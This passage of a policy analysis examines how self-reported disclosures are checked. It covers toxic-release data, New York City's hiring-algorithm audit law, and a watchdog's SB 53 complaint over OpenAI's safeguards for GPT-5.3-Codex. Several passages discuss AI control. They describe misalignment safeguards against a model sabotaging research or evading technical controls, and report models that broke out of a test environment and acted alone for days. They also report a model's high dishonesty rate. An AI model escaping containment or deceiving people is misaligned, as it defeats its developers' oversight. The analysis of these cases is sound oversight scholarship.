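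They also depend on EPA having something to compare a figure with. When a plant sends chemicals to a public sewage works, EPA uses default percentages to estimate how much ends up in the environment, and the plant may replace these with its own. EPA's inspector general (2020) found that such edits reduced reported releases in certain transfer data by about 3.4 million pounds, or 19 percent, between 2014 and 2017. Some of the edits may well have been right, since a plant can have better information about where its waste goes than a national default provides, but EPA could not tell because it did not require evidence for them.

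### Comparing reports with the air outside

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the air releases that plants reported with the concentrations recorded by EPA's pollution monitors, which the plants did not control. The plants had reported large drops, but the monitors did not always show similar ones. According to Currie and Schmieder's summary, the study found that plants underreported lead and nitric acid.

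A mismatch like this is a reason to investigate, but it is far from proof against any one company. A monitor measures all the pollution that reaches it, whether from a reporting plant, an exempt business or a passing truck, and the weather affects the reading. If reported releases halve and the reading doesn't change, the reports may be false or another source may have grown.

Their second test looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, the first digit is d with probability

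P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of the numbers in many data sets start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. For example, a quantity growing at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with 1 as its first digit than with 9. People who invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that if higher first digits were less common in the monitor readings for a chemical, they should also be less common in the releases that plants reported.

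A Benford's law test can raise doubts about the figures for a whole chemical, but it cannot identify the plant responsible. Honest rounding can also disturb the digits. If every plant halved its true figure, the reports would still follow the law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant does not change the pattern. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) later applied the law to lead reports over time, and its title calls the improvement "a puzzle". A closer fit to the law is consistent with more careful estimates, but those estimates may be just as biased as before.

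There is evidence of bias in one industry. Currie and Schmieder cite a 2007 study by Koehler and Spengler that found aluminum producers systematically underreported their releases.

Their own work offers some indirect evidence for the inventory's accuracy. They compared changes in reported air releases within US counties with the health of newborns, using chemicals and industries whose reporting rules stayed the same from 1988 to 1999. Higher reported releases were associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights. The association was stronger for chemicals known to harm development than for others, and stronger for leaks near the ground than for smokestack emissions, which travel farther. Invented figures would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but figures that were all too low by the same proportion could.

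### Real reductions and changes on paper

Manufacturers reported 46 percent fewer toxic releases in 1999 than in 1988, and most of the decline came in the first five years. People often credit disclosure for this decline, which Graham and Miller (2001) examined in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*.

A fair comparison between years must use the same list of chemicals, because EPA keeps changing the list. EPA's *Year-to-Year Comparison of Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2022) notes, for example, that most forms of sulfuric acid left the list in 1994 and most forms of hydrochloric acid in 1995. A plant that released the same amount of acid each year would appear to have cut its releases. Adding industries raises the totals, as happened when metal mines, electric utilities and several other industries first reported for 1998. The next year the mines reported 4.0 billion pounds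 and the utilities 1.2 billion, compared with 2.3 billion from the original manufacturers, so toxic pollution would appear to have roughly tripled in the raw totals.

The 46 percent figure accounts for these changes, but some later announcements did not. OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* points out that the small decline EPA publicized for 2004 came mainly from new reporting standards for mining, and that releases otherwise rose slightly. Reported totals can also fall because plants stop reporting. According to *1994 and 1995 Canada and US Data Compared*, facilities that did not report for 1995 accounted for almost half of the net US decrease that year. Some may have closed or fallen below the reporting threshold, and others may have failed to file.

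Reported emissions can also change sharply when plants change how they estimate them. In 1994 paper mills adopted new ways of estimating their methanol emissions, and some mills' reported emissions rose tenfold. A plant can also lower its reported waste by reclassifying on-site recycling as recovery within the process, which it does not have to report. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to such changes on paper.

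Natan and Miller's telephone survey of plants, *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), was much more favorable. According to Currie and Schmieder, it found that changes in operations and production explained more than 90 percent of the reductions in releases. Both results can be right, because waste includes material that a plant recycles or treats, where definitions leave more room for reclassification, while releases are only what enters the environment. But the 90 percent figure is also partly self-reported, because Natan and Miller asked plants to explain their own reports.

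Even a real reduction may have little to do with disclosure. Three paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the national fall in releases to surface water after 1988. One had closed, one was running below capacity because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution controls under a settlement with the EPA.

### Checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Most of the releases in the inventory were legal, so a plant that honestly reported a high figure might get bad publicity but was not usually admitting a violation. An AI developer has more to gain from a false report, because it may have to delay a launch if it honestly reports a dangerous capability. Even with the same checks, error rates in AI disclosures would probably be higher than those found in the inventory.

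Outsiders could check the chemical reports because they described a physical quantity. Solvent that leaves a plant has a weight whether or not anyone measures it, and a plant cannot release more than it bought, made or had in stock. There is no comparable limit on what a developer can claim about an AI model's capabilities. Testers can observe a capability only by trying to draw it out, and the result depends on their skill, their tools and the number of attempts. If a model gives dangerous help in 1 percent of independent attempts, a developer that tries 100 times has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. It could then honestly report that it found no dangerous help, but the report would be misleading, because a criminal who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly get some.

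The state laws decide which models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. Like the pounds of chemicals reported in the inventory, computation is a physical quantity. The main defect of pounds is that they do not measure how toxic the chemicals are or who breathes them, and computation has a similar defect because it does not measure what a model can do.

Congress also required every plant to report in the same unit and on the same form. The state AI laws let each developer choose the tests and thresholds in its safety framework, so two developers that both report an acceptable risk may mean different things. Legislators could make results easier to compare by prescribing a common test. This would help even though developers would prepare for the test, much as executives in the 1990s looked for quick ways to get off the lists of top polluters.

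Outsiders can partly check a developer's claims by testing its released models. Testing a model has one advantage over reading an air monitor, because the tester knows which company's product is responsible. If a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, one clear demonstration of that capability refutes the claim. A failed attempt proves much less, because the tester may have lacked skill, or the developer's filters may have blocked answers that the underlying model could give. Outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally.

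AI disclosure entirely lacks the last condition, a large number of comparable reports. About 21,000 manufacturing plants reported to the inventory for 1999. Suppose careless estimating had lowered the share of figures starting with 1 from 30 percent to 25 percent. Among 10,000 figures, about 500 fewer would start with 1, far more than chance would explain. Among 20 figures, the shortfall would be only one, which could easily be chance. A few large developers releasing a few models each will not generate enough data for this test. California's anonymized incident totals will not help either, because the test needs individual figures like those the inventory publishes for each plant.

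The best evidence on the accuracy of individual forms came from the site visits, which required access to the plants' own records but not outside monitors or thousands of reports. An outsider with a right to read a developer's test logs could use them to check the developer's disclosures in the same way.

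## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and enforcement by complaint

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city has enforced it since July 2023, so it has a longer enforcement record than any state law on frontier models. Like those laws, it requires companies to publish documents about systems that outsiders cannot inspect. University researchers and state auditors have each tried to find out how well employers comply.

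### The duties and the penalties

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids an employer to screen candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before it uses the tool. It must also tell each candidate who lives in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

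The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, 95 of 226 Black men advance (42.0 percent), compared with 215 of 412 white men (52.2 percent), who have the highest rate of any group. Dividing the first rate by the second gives Black men an impact ratio of 0.81. If the tool scores people instead of choosing them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

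The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could lead to about $547,000 in penalties. If an audit costs $50,000, then by the test p × f > g it would be worth paying for if the chance of receiving the maximum penalty for the whole year were above about 9 percent.

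The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) was responsible for catching violators, but it mainly waited for complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She called its method "education-first".

Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* (2024), the main academic study of the law, states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. But *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, says that the law lets the city's lawyers go to court without waiting for a complaint and that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The state auditors also concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement.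 Relying on complaints therefore looks more like a choice by a department short of money and expertise than a legal limit.

The law gives applicants no private right of action over a missing audit or notice. It preserves any right they already have to sue, for example over discrimination.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by a software score therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weighs its score equally with a recruiter's opinion does not.

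An outsider cannot see how much weight a hiring manager gives to a score. The law also has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that its tool falls outside the definition. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls this a loophole, since employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role.

### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* tested what a determined job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students received an hour of training and a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. They searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes and saved anything that might be an audit report or a notice. The researchers then discarded the false matches.

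In the whole sample, 18 employers (5 percent) had posted audit reports, 13 (3 percent) had posted notices, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The documents were hard to find, and students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages.

These figures do not mean that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Where the students found nothing posted, the employer might not use such a tool, might have posted the documents somewhere they did not look, or might send its notices by email, which they could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Other employers may be breaking the law because they have never heard of it, are using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or have an audit and are keeping it private. Others may have decided that the law does not cover their tool,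 and an outsider can't tell whether they are right.

*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem: a missing document proves nothing because nobody outside the company knows whether it was required. The estimated compliance rate therefore depends heavily on how many employers used covered tools. If 10 percent of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used them, about 27 owed an audit, and the 14 that posted one make the compliance rate roughly half. If 50 percent used them, about 134 owed an audit and about a tenth complied. The study could not determine which percentage was closer to the truth.

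Asking the employers helped only a little. The nonprofit Consumer Reports wrote to them on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied, 23 of whom said the law did not apply. Two employers supplied audits that the students had missed. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs in order to comply. The law had changed that employer's behavior, but the only public sign was a missing audit, which would also be missing from a violator's website.

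The audits that employers posted looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The researchers could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

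An employer with a bad audit result has a strong motive to keep it private. A posted ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's penalties. The gain from hiding the audit, g in the deterrence formula, includes avoiding the expected cost of that case, so the employers with the worst results are the hardest to deter.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools during the audit period, July 2023 to June 2025.

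This was partly because complaints got lost. The auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the helpline misrouted 75 percent of these calls, which never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Two complaints in two years is so few, though, that misrouting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

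The auditors also repeated the department's one broad check, a review of the published audits of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The auditors did not prove that these were breaches, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases, and much of what the department missed was in public documents. DLA Piper notes that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

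Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. All of them had therefore already met the law's most visible requirement. The review could not detect employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing, which is the more serious breach.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, more help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would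 not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors found.

That reply is hard to defend, because a department that learns of violations mainly through complaints, and receives only two, will have little evidence of non-compliance even if many employers are breaking the law.

### A more aggressive department in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the City Council in May that the department had authority to employ 561 people, the most in its history, but had filled only 409 posts. He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, none of them under Local Law 144. The list covered only highlights, so it does not rule out smaller cases under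 the law, but enforcing it was evidently not among the department's main achievements.

This could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and noted that the department had a new research and analytics division for complex investigations. The division might supply some of the expertise the department lacked when it reviewed the 32 companies.

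Lawmakers have also returned to the subject, but so far with more studies and proposals than new duties. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a report on how automated employment decision tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with a complaint portal. The portal would fix the misrouted calls, but applicants would not learn from it that an employer had used a tool on them. State bills that Fisher Phillips describes would go further by letting applicants sue employers and the tools' developers and vendors.

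### Why applicants rarely complain

An applicant normally learns about a hiring tool from the employer's notice. If the employer uses a tool without giving the required notice, the applicant sees only a rejection, or no reply at all, and has no reason to suspect a violation or file a complaint.

Even a proper notice may not give applicants enough information to complain. In its public guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, but the law does not require the notice to include the name. Applicants also have little to gain from complaining, since the law gives them no share of any penalty and a complaint will not get them the job.

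As a result, employers that have partly complied are the most exposed to complaints. Critics can examine a flawed audit if a company posts it, but they have almost nothing to work with if it doesn't post one. If the department acts only on complaints, p is higher for a company that posts a flawed audit than for one that posts nothing, and an employer with doubts about its audit may be safer not posting it.

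### How far this applies to frontier developers

This problem is much smaller when a law covers only a few well-known companies. Coverage under the state AI laws depends on computing use and revenue, not on how much weight a manager gives to a score, so the leading developers can hardly deny that they are covered. If six developers had to publish a safety framework and only five had done so, anyone could identify the one that had not complied.

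Their documents also get much more expert attention than a hiring audit in the footer of a careers page. Researchers, journalists and competitors read system cards soon after release, and watchdog groups read them closely enough to file complaints, as one did under SB 53 over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Even in New York City, outside researchers drew up the lists that the department worked from. With so few companies to watch, outside groups could plausibly check every public filing.

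They would still face the New York problem wherever a duty depends on a judgment made inside the company. A safety framework might promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of danger, but let the developer's own staff judge whether it has. If the staff decide it hasn't, outsiders see a model without the safeguards and can't tell whether the developer broke its promise or the promise didn't apply. Outsiders are in the same position when an employer decides that its hiring tool falls outside Local Law 144.

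AI developers have the same motive to withhold bad results, since a frank account of a dangerous result could help someone who later sues over harm.

New York's department relied on complaints partly because it could not examine every employer in the city. An office that oversees a handful of developers has much less reason to wait for complaints, since it could read each framework and system card when it is published. It would need staff who can recognize flaws in these documents, though, or it could miss problems as the department did when it reviewed the 32 companies.

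## California's SB 53 and the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law. The group relied on two documents that OpenAI had published, the model's system card and the company's safety framework. It argued that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework required, and the dispute centered on one row of a table.

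### What the Attorney General can penalize

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a compliant version of a required document, makes a banned false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause allows a suit "only by the Attorney General".

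The word "compliant" allows the state to seek a penalty for a document that exists but omits something the law requires. By contrast, a plaintiff suing over a false form under EPCRA's citizen-suit section would have to argue that the company had never completed the form.

Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under SB 53, though some of its duties apply to them. With each release, they must publish a basic report that includes details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

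The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements, and the statement must have been reasonable as well as made in good faith. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework and fails to follow it has still committed a violation, although a court might consider the violation less severe.

Much of the evidence stays out of public view. When developers redact published documents, they must keep the redacted material for five years, but SB 53 has no clause on who may ask to see it. Incident reports and reports from covered employees are both exempt from California's public records law.

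So are summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which the developer must send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The office may share incident and employee reports with other state agencies, but the sharing clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. It is therefore unclear whether the Attorney General could get them without a formal demand.

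### Why the maximum fell from $10 million

An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cut among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) likewise attributed the weakening of the law to industry lobbying.

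The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, added the good-faith exception and made the internal-use assessments confidential. In the earlier example of a developer that lies about a $200,000 round of testing and has a 5 percent chance of a penalty, the old maximum would have made the expected penalty $500,000, enough to deter the lie. Under the final law, the expected penalty is $50,000. The audits would probably also have raised the chance of a penalty above 5 percent.

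### The disputed row

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A table lists each level's threshold, the harm that could follow and the safeguards. A model is High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

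GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, the company did this as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

For a model at that level, one item in the table's safeguards column calls for safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model in a "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The safeguards are supposed to stop such a model from causing harm, for instance by sabotaging research, while the company's staff are using it.

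That item has no condition about autonomy, but the column beside it, which describes the possible harm, includes one. The column's first paragraph covers attackers using the model to launch more cyberattacks. The second opens with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and warns that a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

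The Midas Project read the safeguards column as a list of what a High rating requires. OpenAI would then have needed the misalignment safeguards once it treated the model as High and used it widely inside the company. OpenAI read the condition in the harm column as applying to the safeguards too, so that a model without long-range autonomy wouldn't need them. In the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous", explained what it had meant and promised to make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

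Other parts of the framework support both sides. OpenAI can point out that the column's heading calls the safeguards "guidelines" and that its procedure for choosing them starts with the ways harm could plausibly occur in a particular deployment. If a deployment has no plausible route to the harm, it may not need safeguards against it.

The framework supports the Midas Project's reading by listing a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI would argue that a model lacks autonomy when assessing the safeguards, not use that as a reason to skip them. A separate table on less developed risk areas also has an entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any main area. Taken literally, though, that entry would also have covered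 earlier models that OpenAI had rated High for biology, and the column is headed only "Potential response".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, said that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The post predates the dispute over the framework's meaning. In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the framework's wording was unambiguous. He was unconvinced by OpenAI's explanation and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, agreed with them.

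The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because a reader who wanted to know which safeguards were mandatory would look in the safeguards column. But the phrase about autonomy had been in the table since April 2025, so OpenAI did not invent that condition after the complaint.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether the model could act alone for long periods. Its framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands. It told Nolan that the model had not shown the ability on these tests and that internal experts, including its Safety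 Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Some evidence in the system card points the other way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

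Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had applied inconsistent standards. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, yet it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy even though it could not rule out such autonomy either. This is a serious criticism of OpenAI's judgment but a weaker legal argument, because the framework lets OpenAI decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and does not require the cautious approach.

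The two sides disagreed much less about OpenAI's safeguards. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it checked the activity afterwards and could not block it as it happened. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes. It therefore came close to conceding that, if the misalignment rule applied, the company had not met it.

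The same document may contain a second violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher notes that OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating, while the passage about inadequate monitoring is on page 29. The Attorney General could argue that the introduction was misleading. OpenAI could answer that it meant the safeguards it believed were required and that it had disclosed the limits itself. The good-faith exception allows this sort of defense.

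### What outsiders could not see

The critics could make their complaint because OpenAI had published a fairly specific rule and disclosed both the model's rating and the weakness of its monitoring. They could not see how many employees were using the model or for what. The rule covers only "large-scale" internal deployment, a term the framework does not define. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that using the model had helped the team finish it much faster, which suggests heavy use but does not establish its scale.

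They also could not see the full evidence on autonomy or how the Safety Advisory Group assessed it. In its framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports this group receives and the reasons for its decisions. Employees may request a summary, but the public has no such right.

The most important missing evidence is about what OpenAI meant when it wrote the rule. Drafts from early 2025 might show that OpenAI always intended the autonomy condition. Messages from early 2026 might instead show that staff noticed the ambiguity only after they realized the new model had triggered the rule. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently" noticed the problem, which fits either account. The evidence would help determine whether OpenAI made its statements in good faith, and could affect how severely a court would judge a failure to follow the framework.

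### The Attorney General's response and powers

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. That policy protects companies from suspicion over baseless complaints, but outsiders cannot tell whether the state is examining this complaint, has rejected it or never took it up.

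SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to answer complaints from the public. It creates a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but that channel does not cover complaints that a developer broke its framework. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized totals of employee reports each year, but does not have to publish the number of outside complaints or investigations.

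SB 53 has no subpoena clause, but the Attorney General can use California's general law on state investigations, sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code. Before filing a lawsuit, the head of a state department can demand documents, testimony and written answers under this law. If a company refuses, the department can ask a court to order it to comply. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that such a demand must serve an investigation the agency has authority to conduct, not be too indefinite, and seek reasonably relevant information. The agency does not first have to prove a violation.

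The Attorney General could therefore demand the framework's drafts, the autonomy results, the Safety Advisory Group's records, data on internal use and unredacted copies of published documents. OpenAI could withhold confidential legal advice, which might include some of the discussion about what the rule meant. OpenAI had also already said that it lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy, so a demand for records could not produce results from such a test.

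The public documents gave the state a reason to investigate and a good idea of what to request. If OpenAI had written nothing about its monitoring or the ambiguity, the Attorney General would have had the same legal power but much less reason to use it.

The dispute returned in July 2026, after two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Under OpenAI's own interpretation, a model with both capabilities should have had safeguards when the company used it widely. However, the intrusion does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex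 had the same capability in February.

In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### The incentive to promise less

Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had broken the law, but he also saw a drawback in penalizing it. The company would be punished for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A developer with a vaguer framework and a less candid system card would have given its critics fewer grounds for complaint.

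Outsiders can spot a breach more easily when a company's promise is precise. Gallagher describes a framework that xAI, an AI company, published in August 2025, before SB 53 applied. It barred the release of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50 percent on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could compare the two numbers. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty at an "acceptable" level, nobody outside the company could have shown that the release broke the promise.

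OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has both precise and loose passages. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The framework lets OpenAI's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. It also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, although OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

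Some of the thresholds are also hard to apply. A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached this level, but conceded that it was unclear whether the flaws they used were severe enough to count.

A developer can also leave its detailed promises out of the document that the law makes binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, the framework sets out levels of risk but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level, and the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

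OpenAI made a similar division three months after the complaint. On May 28, 2026, it announced a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that include some "beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI now designates the new document as its framework under SB 53. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to "appropriate safety mitigations" and omits the disputed rule on misalignment. Its highest level of cyber risk has almost the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but without the promise to halt further development.

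OpenAI may have an innocent reason for having two documents. The Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts far lower. The new document uses the legal thresholds and also covers European rules. Whatever the reason, a complaint like the one in February would now be harder to bring, because the broken promise would be in a document that SB 53 does not clearly require OpenAI to follow.

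OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework still has some legal weight, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the framework, the Attorney General could probably sue. But OpenAI could openly depart from the framework without breaking the ban.

Developers also have some control over when a new report is due. SB 53 requires one for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. In February 2026, for example, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that those for the older model applied, and later added that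 it had conducted further ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that users probably had access to the new model for that week without a published assessment of it.

The law counters this incentive mainly by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can then compare the versions and judge the reasons, and a company that markets itself as careful can damage its reputation by publicly weakening its commitments. Changing the framework also does not excuse an earlier breach.

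This protection is limited because the developer may publish its reasons after the change has taken effect, nobody has to approve them, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether a change is material. OpenAI presented its February note as an explanation of what the rule had always meant, so by its account there was no change to justify. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and revise it as needed, requiring only that the company follow the current version and be honest about it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to the safeguards column before it released the model.

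Publishing reasons may not stop a company from weakening a promise, either. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said publicly that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But any developer faces the same pressure if its framework requires expensive safeguards when its own staff find that a model has certain capabilities.

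Lawmakers could limit vague promises by setting minimum standards. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whose view Gallagher reports, says that leaving such standards out is arguably one of SB 53's strengths, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define best practices. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards but does not want companies to write them either, and proposes leaving them to an expert body like the one that sets US accounting rules.

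California might be able to demand more detail under the existing law. A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and internal use. The Attorney General could argue that a framework with only general assurances describes too little to be "compliant". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law. SB 53 gives no agency express authority to set that level by regulation, so a court or new legislation may have to set it.

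### A year's missing report under EPCRA and SB 53

Suppose a chemical plant files its toxic release form a year late and an AI developer publishes its report on a new model a year late. EPCRA's original maximum of $25,000 applies to each day of delay, while SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million but has no rule for counting violations. The table shows the maximum penalty for each, including what SB 53 would allow if a court counted violations by the day.

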